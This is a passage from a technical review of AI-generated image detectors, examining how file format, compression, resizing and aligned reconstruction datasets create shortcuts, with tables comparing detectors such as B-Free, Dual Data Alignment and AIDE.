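Each of the three estimates has a standard error of about 0.009. On average, then, the encoding change accounts for the whole improvement.

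Removing the features had an average effect of about zero because two opposite effects cancelled out. It raised PR-AUC by 0.036 when only the generated images had been re-encoded, and lowered it by 0.035 when both classes had been. A plausible explanation is that the features made the team's encoder easy to detect, which gave away the label in the first case but not in the second, where the features mostly supplied useful evidence. Kuturin and colleagues therefore put the features back and combined them with symmetric encoding in their final detector.

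The loss is much more certain than the gain. Going by the spreads in the table, the gain from removing the features has a standard error of about 0.019, so it could easily be chance. The loss has a standard error of about 0.004, although three runs give only a rough idea of the spread.

The gain from symmetric encoding also depends on the features; it was 0.212 with them and 0.141 without them. Both figures are far larger than the variation between seeds, and Kuturin and colleagues reproduced ten of the twelve runs on separate machines. But every run used the same encoder and photographs from one marketplace, so the standard error does not cover how much the effect would vary with another host or another collection of generated pictures.

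The comparison also combines encoding with resizing, since Kuturin and colleagues describe the resize to 1,200 pixels only for the symmetric version of the dataset. If photographs and generated pictures differed in size, some of the 0.176 change may come from removing that difference, like much of the gain in GenImage. Resizing both classes but re-encoding only one would separate the two effects.

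### Why removing the features did so little

The detector got information about format from the encoder's outputs as well as from the 44 features. With only the encoder's outputs, the detector trained on asymmetrically encoded images still scored 0.998 on re-encoded test files and only 0.716 on native ones. This is nearly the same failure as with the features included, which would be unlikely if the encoder captured almost no codec traces.

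Studies of other encoders also found that file format affects their outputs. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that a linear classifier on the outputs of some frozen vision-language encoders could identify, with more than 80% accuracy, which of six JPEG settings had been applied to an image. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, built a detector on another PE-Core encoder, and most of the improvement from their correction step came from correcting for format.

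Switching off the 44 features is therefore a weak model-side repair. It closes one route by which format reaches the classifier but leaves a wider one open, and it discards any information the features carry about generation. A stronger repair would act on the encoder's outputs, as *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) does with an added layer trained to suppress JPEG traces. The factorial shows that symmetric encoding worked better than removing these particular features, but it does not show whether dataset-side repair is better than model-side repair in general.

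The run with eight encoding histories suggests a simpler model-side repair that requires no retraining, which is to save every incoming file as WebP at quality 80 before scoring it. On the balanced sample of 3,000 images, the detector from the first repair had a PR-AUC of 0.912 without this step and 0.986 with it.

The score of 0.986 after re-encoding is higher than the final detector's 0.975 on native files, but re-encoding also raised the final detector's score to 0.997. Anyone using this repair would have to set a new decision threshold, because re-encoding moves some photographs across the old one. Part of the 0.986 may come from older compression traces that the new save did not remove.

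### Format and label in the native test

Kuturin and colleagues treat the native test as decisive because they believe it contains the files that a detector would encounter in use. But every photograph in it is a WebP file and every generated picture is a JPEG, so format still predicts the label, which is why the unrepaired detector scored 0.9999. The test can expose a detector that has learned the wrong association for these files, as the first repair's detector had, but it cannot distinguish a detector that recognises generation from one that treats JPEG traces as a sign of it.

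In the symmetrically encoded training set, the generated pictures had still been JPEGs before their final WebP save. A detector could learn to detect traces of that JPEG save despite the later compression. In native files, the JPEG save is the most recent one and its traces should be easier to detect, so using them would improve the detector's test score. In the factorial, this could account for some of the 0.176 from symmetric encoding and some of the 0.035 that the forensic features add.

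A detector in a marketplace would probably not receive this combination of formats either. The hosting service re-encodes the photographs that shoppers upload. A detector that ran before this step would receive photographs as they came from people's phones, while one that ran afterwards would receive both kinds of photograph as WebP files from the service's own encoder.

The generated files are not strictly native either. Kuturin and colleagues describe them in one place as exactly what the generators returned, but in another they say they converted the images to JPEG at quality 85 and cropped them to 3:4.

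The run with eight histories is a fairer comparison because both classes go through each added step. The next table gives PR-AUC on the balanced sample, where chance is 0.5. In the last row, each file's history depends on a hash of its name (a fixed calculation with an effectively random result), so the added processing carries no information about the label.

| Processing added to both classes | First repair | Final detector |
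|---|---|---|
| None (native files) | 0.912 | 0.975 |
| WebP, quality 80 | 0.986 | 0.997 |
| JPEG, quality 85 | 0.839 | 0.947 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.868 | 0.980 |
| Assigned at random | 0.846 | 0.977 |

The final detector did better under all eight histories, including those not shown here. Its score was no lower under random assignment than on native files, while the detector from the first repair lost 0.066. This is better evidence for symmetric encoding than the native test alone, because an advantage based only on the latest file format would disappear in the last row. Differences left by earlier saves can still help a detector.

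### Traces that survived

Kuturin and colleagues also measured how well the 44 features alone could identify generated images. They trained the same small classifier on three versions of a smaller dataset, in which 25.4% of the images were generated. The asymmetric and symmetric versions each used one of the two repairs. In the third, a hash of each file's name determined its final format, making the format unrelated to the label. PR-AUC on validation images was as follows.

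| Dataset | The 44 features alone | The encoder alone |
|---|---|---|
| Only generated images re-encoded | 0.9252 | 1.0000 |
| Both classes re-encoded | 0.7145 | 0.9926 |
| Final format assigned at random | 0.5927 | 0.9893 |

Chance is 0.254, so the features still separated the classes after both kinds of repair. Kuturin and colleagues estimate that random assignment removed about half of what had survived symmetric encoding, but the features' advantage over chance fell only from 0.461 to 0.339, or by about a quarter.

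They interpret the surviving signal as compression history. Some of it probably is, because random assignment changes only the last save, and the generated pictures share an earlier JPEG save that the photographs lack. But forensic researchers also use spectra and filtered noise to find traces of generators, so a legitimate detector should also score above chance. The drop of 0.122 between the last two rows is easier to interpret. Those rows use the same images and differ only in how the final format was assigned, so the drop probably reflects format information that a uniform final encode had left readable.

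Kuturin and colleagues also conclude that their final detector barely uses the forensic features. Adding them to the encoder's outputs raised validation PR-AUC on the symmetric dataset by only 0.0009, but a classifier that already scores 0.9926 has almost no room to improve. In the factorial, the same features added 0.035 on native files, so the conclusion seems too strong.

The probe's results conflict more seriously with those of the factorial. The classifier trained on the asymmetric dataset scored 1.0000 on native files, both with the encoder alone and with the features added. The corresponding detectors in the factorial scored 0.716 and 0.680. Kuturin and colleagues do not explain the difference.

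The share of generated images cannot explain the difference. PR-AUC rises with the share of positives, which was 25.4% in the probe and 9.2% in the factorial. But the detector from the first repair scored only 0.912 on native files in the balanced sample, where the share was 50%. At 25.4%, it should score between 0.67 and 0.91.

The score of 1.0000 would be expected from a classifier trained on the files as collected, so this part of the probe may have used the wrong training images. The "native" files may also have been processed first. The paper lists only the symmetric dataset as a data source for this experiment, so readers cannot check either possibility.

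The symmetric dataset shows a smaller mismatch of the same kind, with native files scoring 0.991 in the probe but 0.892 in the factorial and 0.975 in the balanced sample. Until someone resolves the conflict, the factorial deserves more weight because it covers the full test set and has repeated runs. The score of 0.9252 for the features alone on the asymmetric dataset is also in doubt, because it comes from the same part of the probe as the native scores that look impossible.

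The final detector's decisions still depend on file history. Of all the images, 33.0% changed class under at least one of the eight histories. The share was 59.1% among generated pictures, which implies about 7% among photographs. The median image's probability moved by only 0.0001 across the histories because most probabilities stayed close to zero or one, although a large minority changed substantially.

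Some of these changes would happen with any detector, because compression can erase generator traces. But erasure alone does not explain the JPEG results. Heavier compression should erase more, yet the final detector scored higher at quality 50 (0.980) than at quality 85 (0.947). Kuturin and colleagues had stored the generated pictures at quality 85, so saving photographs at that quality may give them a trace that only generated pictures had carried during training. Checking whether the extra errors at quality 85 were mostly false alarms on photographs would test this idea.

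The final detector's performance varied between generators, which suggests that it does not rely on format alone. On native files, its PR-AUC was 0.954 for pictures from Riverflow but 0.366 for pictures from Microsoft's MAI-Image. All ten generators' pictures had gone through the same JPEG save, so a detector that relied only on traces of that save should have detected them about equally well.

Tests on unfamiliar generators are harder to interpret. Before the second repair, Kuturin and colleagues left one generator at a time out of training and scored between 0.9904 and 0.9998 on six of them. They distrusted these results because a format trace shared by all the generators would carry over to a new one. After the repair, they left out whole families and scored 0.979 on FLUX, 0.921 on GPT Image and 0.919 on Nano Banana. These lower scores are more believable, but every generated picture had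 still gone through the shared JPEG save before its final encode. Each score also comes from only 629 to 815 generated pictures.

Neither repair affects what the pictures show. Nine of the ten most common product categories among the generated pictures are sports nutrition, and together they make up about 27% of the generated class. Kuturin and colleagues acknowledge that a detector could learn to associate tubs of protein powder with fakes. They did not measure accuracy by category, so nobody knows whether the final detector uses this cue.

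### The risk in a symmetric JPEG repair

Kuturin and colleagues also wrote the code for a version of the dataset that would give both classes a final JPEG encode, but they never trained a detector on it, partly because identical processing could create a new shortcut. Such a detector would have helped show whether the benefit of symmetric encoding depends on using WebP.

JPEG's block grid starts at the top-left corner of the image. The generated pictures had been JPEGs from the start, so unless they are cropped or resized, the blocks of a second JPEG save fall exactly on the old ones. The photographs had been through WebP and, by the team's account, no longer had their original grid. After the same final save, only the generated pictures would show two aligned rounds of JPEG compression, and a detector could use that as a sign of generation.

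The planned safeguard was to shift each image by a random 0 to 7 pixels before saving it. If the shift is random both horizontally and vertically, 63 of the 64 possible shifts move the old grid out of line with the new one. This would break the link between alignment and the label. But the generated pictures would still contain an older JPEG grid at some offset, and a detector might learn to find it.

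To match the photographs more closely, generated pictures could go through the hosting service's encoder before any shared final save. Their last two processing steps would then be the same as the photographs'.

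## Generated images rebuilt from real ones

Re-encoding and size matching remove the differences between two separate collections one at a time. Building each generated image from a photograph, so that the two form an aligned pair, avoids most of those differences from the start.

The main methods use latent diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion. These models contain an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a small array of numbers, called a latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into pixels. To generate a picture, the model starts from random noise, removes the noise over many steps to get a latent, and decodes it. The decoder leaves faint traces in the pixels of every picture the model makes.

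### Reconstruction without generation

Rajan, Ojha and colleagues, in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, leave out the denoising. They encode a photograph and decode it again straight away:

generated image = decoder(encoder(photograph)).

The copy looks almost identical to the photograph and has the same dimensions, but Rajan and colleagues label it as fake because it carries the decoder's traces. They made copies of 179,257 photographs from COCO and LSUN, two standard collections, and trained a ResNet-50 to tell the photographs from the copies. In a second version, called Sync, every photograph in a training batch appears with its copy, and both are cropped and distorted in the same way.

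Rajan and colleagues mainly compare their detectors with one by Corvi and colleagues, which was trained the same way on the same photographs, but its generated pictures were made from text prompts. Those pictures were all 256 by 256 pixels, while most of the COCO photographs were larger. During training, the software cut a random piece from each image and resized it to 256 pixels. This always enlarged the pieces of generated pictures but shrank many pieces of photographs, so the Corvi detector learned to treat shrinking as a sign of a real image. When Rajan and colleagues shrank 500 Stable Diffusion pictures, the Corvi detector's scores for "fake" fell quickly, while the aligned detectors' scores fell much more gradually.

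The next table gives the share of images classified correctly after random compression, resizing, blur and colour changes. Playground and Latent Consistency are two other latent diffusion models.

| Test images | Corvi | Aligned | Aligned, Sync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 98.4% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Stable Diffusion | 77.8% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| Playground | 24.3% | 61.3% | 76.4% |
| Latent Consistency | 58.3% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

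The Corvi detector caught at least 96.9% of unprocessed pictures from five of the six generators tested, so testing only on unprocessed images would have missed most of its weakness. The aligned detector also needed less training data. When trained on 1,000 pairs and set to flag 5% of real photographs, it caught 83.4% of generated pictures, compared with 46.5% for the Corvi detector trained on the same number of images.

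Rajan and colleagues then replaced the photographs with 100,000 abstract images drawn by short graphics programs. A detector trained on these images and their copies still caught almost all unprocessed generated pictures, including 99.8% of Playground's, but it mislabelled 15% of photographs. The content of the training images seems to matter less than how the two classes differ.

However, the pairs do not match completely. The aligned detector still associated WebP traces with real photographs, because the autoencoder did not reproduce those traces in the copies. The detector trained on abstract images was much less sensitive to WebP. Rajan and colleagues knew those images had been saved as JPEGs, so they saved the copies as JPEGs too.

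### Regenerating the image and changing its content

A copy made by the autoencoder alone lacks any traces that denoising would add. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024) includes denoising in its training method, B-Free. The method uses Stable Diffusion 2.1's inpainting model, which normally replaces a region the user masks. With an empty mask, the model regenerates the whole image and keeps its content. The regenerated images differ from autoencoder copies in coarser detail as well as the finest, so a detector has more to learn from.

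B-Free also varies the content by replacing an object with one from the same or a different category. One version keeps the inpainting model's whole output, and another restores the original background around the new object.

The training set contains about 51,000 photographs and 309,102 generated images. Guillaro and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, on crops of 504 by 504 pixels. They did not resize the images, which avoided adding resampling traces.

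B-Free's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on real and generated images, was 98.1% on five generators from Synthbuster and about 93% on WildRF, a collection of social media images. Rajan and colleagues' detector scored 69.4% and 80.1% on the same sets. But B-Free also uses a different network and averages its scores over several crops of each test image, so the gap does not show how much the training images contributed.

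### Matching the fine detail

In *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) found that photographs and their reconstructed copies still differ in fine detail. They broke both down into wave patterns of increasing fineness, as JPEG does. The photographs had little energy in the finest patterns, probably because of JPEG compression. The copies had much more, because the decoder had filled in detail that the photographs lacked.

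To test whether a detector could use this difference, Chen and colleagues ran SAFE, an existing detector that relies on fine detail, on the copies. It flagged 93% of them. The rate dropped sharply when the researchers removed only the finest patterns, which suggests that SAFE had relied on the extra detail.

Their recipe, Dual Data Alignment, has three steps:

1. Copy a photograph through Stable Diffusion 2.1's autoencoder.
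2. Replace the copy's finer wave patterns with those of the photograph.
3. Blend the result with the photograph, pixel by pixel.

The blend is

x_mix = r · x_real + (1 − r) · x_syn,

where x_syn is the image from the second step and r is a random number between zero and a fixed upper limit.

In the second step, a pattern comes from the photograph if its horizontal or vertical frequency exceeds a threshold. The best threshold was half the frequency range, so only a quarter of the patterns (0.5 × 0.5) come from the autoencoder. The photograph's fine patterns also carry over much of the effect of JPEG compression. But these three steps match compression only indirectly, and JPEG also rounds the coarser patterns, which come from the autoencoder.

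Chen and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on 11,800 COCO photographs and an equal number of aligned counterparts. They estimate that making the counterparts took about 35 minutes, compared with 259 hours for B-Free's generated images. They then trained the same network on plain autoencoder copies, which isolates the effect of the second and third steps. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Test set | Plain copies | Dual Data Alignment |
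|---|---|---|
| GenImage | 86.2% | 95.5% |
| Synthbuster | 85.2% | 94.6% |
| DRCT-2M (Stable Diffusion variants) | 95.8% | 97.4% |
| Chameleon | 62.8% | 74.3% |

For the GenImage test, they first saved the generated pictures as JPEGs at quality 96 to match the photographs.

The remaining trace is hard to detect from a frozen encoder's outputs. When Chen and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on DINOv2's outputs, accuracy averaged 66.0% over seven test sets, compared with 90.6% after fine-tuning. The best frozen encoder they tried, a version of CLIP, reached 76.6%. A team that cleans its training images this thoroughly may also need to retrain the encoder.

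### A trace of one decoder

Once content, size and fine detail match, the main difference left between a real image and its copy is the trace of the autoencoder that made the copy. A detector could learn that trace without learning to recognise other generators.

Rajan and colleagues saw this with FLUX.1-dev, whose latents have 16 channels, compared with four in most versions of Stable Diffusion. Their aligned detector caught 9.6% of 1,950 FLUX images, and the Sync version caught 25.9%. Chen and colleagues did better on FLUX, catching 64.0% with plain copies and 87.0% with Dual Data Alignment. But their detector caught only 73.9% of aligned images made with Stable Diffusion 3.5's autoencoder, compared with at least 98.3% for four other autoencoders.

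Pandey measured how specific the trace is, using a score that needs no training. The method passes an image through an autoencoder and measures how much the outputs of DINOv3, a frozen encoder, change. An image that came from that autoencoder's decoder should hardly change, because it already has the form the decoder produces.

Pandey tried several autoencoders on Synthbuster pictures, with a threshold that flagged 5% of photographs shrunk to the same size. Stable Diffusion 1.4's own decoder caught 99.0% of that model's pictures, but a fine-tuned version of the decoder caught 26.0%. The official release of Stable Diffusion XL includes two slightly different versions of its autoencoder, one of which caught 7% of that model's pictures while the other caught all of them. Pandey tried the second version only after the first had failed, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large gap on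 the same pictures.

Trained detectors are less specific to one decoder. When Pandey retrained a detector on copies from Stable Diffusion 1's original decoder instead of the fine-tuned one, it caught only 5 to 8 percentage points more of the pictures from versions 1.3 and 1.4. The detector trained with the fine-tuned decoder also caught 93.7% of pictures from DALL·E 2, which has no autoencoder, so it must also have learned some other difference between generated pictures and photographs.

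### Adding a second kind of trace

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the term "artifact bias" for the narrow range of traces in aligned training sets (*Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*). In their tests, a Dual Data Alignment detector averaged 90.0% on nine diffusion models but 72.5% on nine GANs, an older type of generator trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real.

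Their remedy adds a second generated counterpart for each photograph. They shrink the photograph to a quarter of its width and height, then restore it to full size with SRGAN, a GAN that enlarges images and generates fine texture. The result has the same content and size as the photograph, but its traces differ from those in an autoencoder copy. They also mix parts of the original photograph into both kinds of counterpart, so that a detector learns to find traces that appear in only part of an image.

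Training one detector on both kinds of counterpart gave disappointing results on several test sets. Li and colleagues attribute this to updates that helped with one kind of trace but harmed the other. Their measurements only weakly support this explanation. The cosine similarity between the two sets of updates averaged 0.015 and was negative in 14 of 50 batches, so the updates were mostly unrelated, with little consistent conflict. Li and colleagues instead trained a separate detector for each kind of trace, froze both, and trained a small network to combine them.

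| Encoder and training method | GANs | Diffusion models | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, Dual Data Alignment | 72.5% | 90.0% | 81.3% |
| DINOv2, two kinds of counterpart | 89.8% | 92.2% | 91.0% |
| DINOv3, Dual Data Alignment | 89.2% | 92.5% | 90.9% |
| DINOv3, two kinds of counterpart | 94.1% | 95.1% | 94.6% |

With DINOv2, the remedy raises the average by 9.7 points, almost all of it from GANs. But switching to DINOv3 without the remedy raises the average by 9.6 points, so much of the weakness on GANs came from the encoder. The remedy still adds 3.7 points with DINOv3, but it lowers the score on Chameleon from 90.8% to 87.9%.

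SRGAN may also introduce a new shortcut. A detector that learns traces of enlargement might flag genuine photographs as generated, because people often enlarge them with software. Testing the detector on genuine photographs enlarged by ordinary software and by a neural network would show how often this happens.

### Putting the original pixels back

Inpainting can help separate the autoencoder's trace from generated content. A latent diffusion model typically passes the whole image through its autoencoder, even to change a small region, so pixels outside that region change slightly too. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu reversed those changes by keeping the generated region and copying the photograph's original pixels back everywhere else. They call this experiment inpainting exchange.

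The benchmark has 30,000 sets of three images: a photograph, an ordinary inpainted version and an exchanged version. The photographs come from four collections and the edits from three inpainting models. Half of the edited regions cover less than about 4% of the image. All three versions were saved as JPEGs in the same way.

The table gives accuracy at telling photographs from each kind of edited image, where guessing would score 50%. The team tested the commercial services Hive Moderation and Sightengine on 1,000 images each.

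| Detector | Ordinary inpainting | Exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Corvi | 94.2% | 55.4% |
| Dual Data Alignment | 97.6% | 58.4% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% |
| Hive Moderation | 91.4% | 54.8% |
| Sightengine | 92.6% | 55.5% |

The generated content is the same in both columns, so the detectors must have relied mostly on changes outside the edited region. Ordinary damage to the image had a smaller effect. After strong blur, an added spot of light or JPEG compression at quality 80, Hive still scored at least 88% and Sightengine at least 69%.

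B-Free held up best, perhaps because its training set already included edited images with the original background restored. When up to a fifth of an image's area was edited, it caught 56% of the edited images, and it flagged only about 3% of photographs. Its balanced accuracy on these small edits is therefore about 77%, well below its score on ordinary inpainting but far above chance. Nebioglu and colleagues argue that B-Free's overall score hides a collapse to chance on small edits, but the 56% covers only edited images, and a detector guessing at random would flag photographs at the same rate.

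A further test used photographs with no generated content. The Corvi detector flagged 1% of untouched photographs but 91% of those that had only been through the autoencoder. Dual Data Alignment flagged 94% of the autoencoded photographs. This matches its training, in which every image labeled "generated" was an autoencoded photograph.

Nebioglu and colleagues conclude that no format difference can explain the drop. But some of the photographs had probably been JPEGs before the shared save, and the autoencoder can erase traces of that earlier compression. Restoring the original pixels brings back those traces along with the camera's sensor noise. This is consistent with one of the team's controls, in which removing noise from the inpainted images and adding new noise with similar statistics reduced the Corvi detector's accuracy only to 83.3%. They attribute the remaining gap to sensor and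 JPEG block patterns that only the original pixels contain. Repeating the experiment with photographs that had never been compressed would show how much of the drop comes from encoding history.

A photograph's encoding history might also explain why the two teams disagree. Nebioglu and colleagues argue that an autoencoder weakens fine detail because its small latent has no room for random sensor noise, but Chen and colleagues found more fine detail after reconstruction. Both could be right if the decoder averages away noise in lightly compressed photographs but adds detail to heavily compressed ones.

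Training on exchanged images helps only partly. An EfficientNet classifier trained on ordinary inpainted images scored 95.2% on such images and 56.7% on exchanged ones. One trained on an equal mixture of both scored 88.8% and 68.1%. Fine-tuning B-Free on ordinary inpainting lowered its accuracy on exchanged images from 81.1% to 62.8%, because the extra training data taught it to rely more on the autoencoder's trace.

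### The trace on web images

Images on the web have often been resized and recompressed, which can remove the autoencoder's trace. Pandey tested this with two versions of a detector trained on photographs and their copies. One version uses only the image, and the other compares the image with a fresh copy. Shrinking images by a quarter and saving them as JPEGs at quality 75 lowered the two versions' scores by 22.5 and 19.0 points, respectively. The score of SimLBR, the detector trained on generated pictures, hardly changed. A mild blur reduced the share of generated pictures caught from 87.9% to 61.1% for the image-only version and from 85.8% to 77.7% for SimLBR.

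Pandey's size-matched version of Chameleon shows the same weakness. The processing control distinguishes the harm caused by extra resizing and compression from the effect of losing the size shortcut. But the estimated effect of size also includes the effect of cropping, which removed about a third of a typical picture.

The table shows the share of generated images detected, with losses in percentage points. RIGID is a training-free detector that adds slight noise to an image and measures how much an encoder's output changes.

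| Detector | Original | Size-matched | Loss from processing | Loss from size and cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLBR | 84.0% | 75.8% | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| Pandey's detector, comparing copies | 49.2% | 37.6% | 11.0 | Less than 1 |
| RIGID with DINOv3 | 29.5% | 15.0% | 10.9 | 3.6 |

Almost all of the 11.6-point drop for Pandey's detector came from the additional processing. Without the control, the drop would have looked like strong evidence that the detector used image size. These detectors resize or crop every image to a square before scoring it, which leaves them little direct information about the original width.

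Pandey also retrained the detector on randomly resized and compressed images. The retrained detector caught 85.3% of generated pictures enlarged by half, up from 72.9%. On the original Chameleon, the share caught stayed almost the same, at 48.1%.

### When the trace is evidence

A reconstruction trace is legitimate evidence if the generators people use leave it in their pictures. It is a shortcut if they do not leave it, or if harmless processing leaves it too. A likelihood ratio expresses its value as

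P(flagged | generated) / P(flagged | real).

In Pandey's test of Stable Diffusion XL, the matching autoencoder flagged 100% of generated pictures and 5% of photographs, a ratio of 20. The other version of the autoencoder flagged 7% and 5%, a ratio of 1.4, so a flag from it is almost worthless as evidence that a picture was generated.

The decoder's trace is good evidence for pictures generated entirely by a latent diffusion model, because the model uses its decoder to make them. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025), a reproduction of Rajan and colleagues' work, found similar frequency patterns in autoencoder copies and fully generated pictures.

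The trace is much less reliable for local edits, because ordinary software can produce images without it. Photoshop's Generative Fill and the "Only masked" setting in Automatic1111, a popular interface for Stable Diffusion, both preserve the original background. The Corvi detector was only 57% to 58% accurate on their output. *DinoLizer* (2025), a method for finding inpainted regions, treats autoencoder traces as a bias to remove.

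The ratio also depends on what happens to genuine photographs. The Corvi detector flagged 89% of ordinary inpainted images and 1% of untouched photographs, a ratio of 89. Suppose that 10% of genuine photographs had passed through an autoencoder without any change to their content. At the measured rate of 91% for such photographs, the false-alarm rate would rise to

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91% = 10%,

and the ratio would fall to about 9. Nobody knows the true share, but Chen and colleagues noticed that some smartphone photographs contain traces like those of generated images, probably because the phones enhance them with AI.

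One way to handle harmless processing is to include examples of it among the real training images. Pandey did this with blur, because autoencoder copies are smoother than photographs and a detector might learn that smooth images are fake. For each photograph, Pandey added a blurred version, labelled real, that had lost about as much detail as the autoencoder copy. Without these examples, the image-only detector's false-alarm rate on degraded GenImage photographs rose from 5.0% to 29.8%.

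The same solution would not work for photographs that have only been through an autoencoder, because plain reconstruction and Dual Data Alignment both use them as their generated class. A team that wanted its detector to classify these photographs as real would have to build its training set another way.

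## Detectors tested with file format separated from the label

The published scores for these repairs come from different tests on different images, so they are a poor guide to which repair leaves a detector less dependent on file format. Two 2026 studies tested a range of detectors under the same format changes. Ricker and colleagues measured how much each detector's scores changed, and Xu and colleagues measured how well each detector still ranked generated pictures above photographs.

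### Bias and lack of robustness

BIAS-ID, the framework that Ricker and colleagues built, scores every image before and after a transformation such as JPEG compression. If C(x) is the detector's estimated probability that image x is generated, and T(x) is the transformed image, the score shift is

Δ(x) = C(T(x)) − C(x).

A positive shift moves the image towards "generated" and a negative one moves it towards "real".

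Bias and lack of robustness can both lower a detector's accuracy, but they move its scores differently. If a detector lacks robustness, compression may erase the traces it needs. Its average score might then rise from 0.1 to 0.4 for photographs and fall from 0.9 to 0.6 for generated pictures. The detector has become less certain without favouring either class, so the two shifts, +0.3 and −0.3, cancel out. A biased detector might instead treat compression itself as a sign of a real photograph. Its average score might then fall from 0.6 to 0.1 for photographs and from 0.9 to 0.4 for generated pictures, and the two shifts add up to −1.0.

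Aggregated transformation sensitivity (ATS) condenses the comparison into one number. At each level of a transformation, such as each JPEG quality, it adds the mean shift for photographs to the mean shift for generated pictures and ignores the sign of the result. It then averages over all L levels:

ATS = (1/L) Σ |mean Δ(photographs) + mean Δ(generated)|.

The result lies between 0 and 2, and higher values mean more bias.

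To test the measure, Ricker and colleagues trained three detectors with known biases. Each was a linear classifier on a frozen CLIP encoder. All three learned from the same 800 photographs and 800 matching FLUX pictures, with only the compression of the images varying between detectors.

| Training images | Mean shift, photographs | Mean shift, generated | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes compressed at random qualities | 0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
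| JPEG photographs, uncompressed generated pictures | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Uncompressed photographs, JPEG generated pictures | 0.624 | 0.252 | 0.876 |

An ordinary robustness test, which compresses both classes equally, would show that both biased detectors lose accuracy, but not that they err toward opposite classes.

Random compression worked much better here than it could on GenImage because the photographs came from RAISE, a collection of raw camera images, and so had no earlier JPEG compression to distinguish them from the generated images. Comparing the three detectors does not fully isolate the effect of balancing formats, because only the balanced detector trained on a wide range of JPEG qualities. A fourth detector, trained on uncompressed images of both classes, would show how much that range contributed to the balanced detector's low score.

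### Six published detectors

Ricker and colleagues then tested six published detectors, mainly on RAISE photographs and Synthbuster's generated pictures. They left out Synthbuster's Firefly pictures, which are PNG files but turned out to have been saved as JPEGs earlier.

| Detector | ATS for JPEG compression |
|---|---|
| B-Free | 0.075 |
| RINE | 0.150 |
| UnivFD | 0.151 |
| DRCT | 0.184 |
| SPAI | 0.275 |
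| AIDE | 1.074 |

AIDE combines CLIP's outputs with features from the finest and coarsest parts of an image. Its ATS is almost equal to that of the detector in the trio trained on JPEG photographs and uncompressed generated images. The most likely reason is that AIDE learned from the same mismatch, since its training images come from GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.4 subset. Ricker and colleagues suggest instead that AIDE is sensitive because it uses fine detail, which JPEG alters. The two explanations are compatible, because the mismatch creates a misleading association between format and label, and the fine-detail features make that association easy to learn.

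Saving the photographs at quality 100, the lightest JPEG setting, cut AIDE's average score for them from 0.64 to 0.14. As in Grommelt and colleagues' test on photographs alone, lost generator traces cannot explain the result, because photographs contain none.

AIDE's scores depended mostly on whether a file had been compressed, yet its average accuracy and AUROC on these images rose under compression. A team that looked only at performance might have wrongly concluded that AIDE copes well with JPEG files.

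B-Free, whose training pairs each photograph with regenerated versions of it, was the least sensitive to JPEG compression. But shrinking affected it more, and rotation affected all six detectors. Turning photographs by 90 degrees raised B-Free's average score for them from 0.02 to 0.34, while its average for generated pictures stayed at 0.93. Turning them by 180 degrees had little effect. The detector seems to use a difference between horizontal and vertical detail that its aligned training images did not remove.

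WebP affected DRCT, RINE and SPAI more than JPEG did, and it shifted DRCT's scores towards "generated". RINE and SPAI tended to label grey versions of generated pictures as real. Ricker and colleagues conclude that none of the six detectors is completely unbiased.

ATS can overstate or understate a detector's reliance on format. Suppose a detector labels an image as generated only when it finds a generator's traces. Compression that erases those traces lowers the scores of generated images but leaves the scores of photographs unchanged. The shifts do not cancel, so this registers as bias in ATS even though the detector learned nothing about file format.

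ATS also depends on a detector's scores for the unprocessed images. UnivFD gave the unprocessed photographs an average of 0.07 and the generated pictures 0.34, so the two averages could fall by at most 0.41 in total, compared with 1.44 for AIDE. A strong association between compression and real photographs would therefore produce a much lower ATS in UnivFD than in AIDE. A measure based on ranking avoids this problem.

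### Swapping formats between the classes

Xu and colleagues took 150 photographs and 150 generated pictures from each of 24 public test sets. They made four versions of every image:

- the file as released
- a JPEG at quality 75
- a WebP at quality 80
- a version processed to imitate three rounds of reposting on social platforms

Choosing one version for the photographs and one for the generated pictures gives 16 pairings. Each pairing's score is its average AUROC over the 24 sets, expressed as a percentage, so chance is 50%.

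The worst pairing is the lowest of the 16 averages. The format gap compares pairings that swap the two formats. If a detector scores 95% with JPEG photographs and WebP generated pictures but 85% with WebP photographs and JPEG generated pictures, the difference is 10 points. Four versions allow six such swaps, and the format gap is the average difference:

format gap = (1/6) Σ |A(a, b) − A(b, a)|,

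where A(a, b) is the AUROC with photographs in version a and generated pictures in version b.

The table gives the results for six of the ten trained detectors in this test.

| Detector | Generated training images | Average AUROC | Format gap | Worst pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | ProGAN | 48.6% | 35.7 | 13.2% |
| GAPL | GenImage, ProGAN and Community Forensics | 77.6% | 26.4 | 45.7% |
| B-Free | Photographs regenerated or edited by Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 80.4% | 7.6 | 70.9% |
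| Dual Data Alignment | Photographs passed through Stable Diffusion 2.1's autoencoder | 84.1% | 6.9 | 75.7% |
| SimplicityPrevails | GenImage, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 92.1% | 3.0 | 88.6% |
| CuRe | GenImage, Stable Diffusion 1.4, re-saved as JPEG | 91.9% | 0.6 | 91.1% |

NPR uses relations between neighbouring pixels. In its worst pairing of formats, it scored a generated picture above a photograph only about 13% of the time, so it usually ranked the two the wrong way round. GAPL also fell below chance under one choice of formats. This is more surprising, because its average AUROC on seven standard benchmarks, with the files as released, was 98.4%, among the highest of all the detectors. GAPL was trained on many generators, but evidently it still used format.

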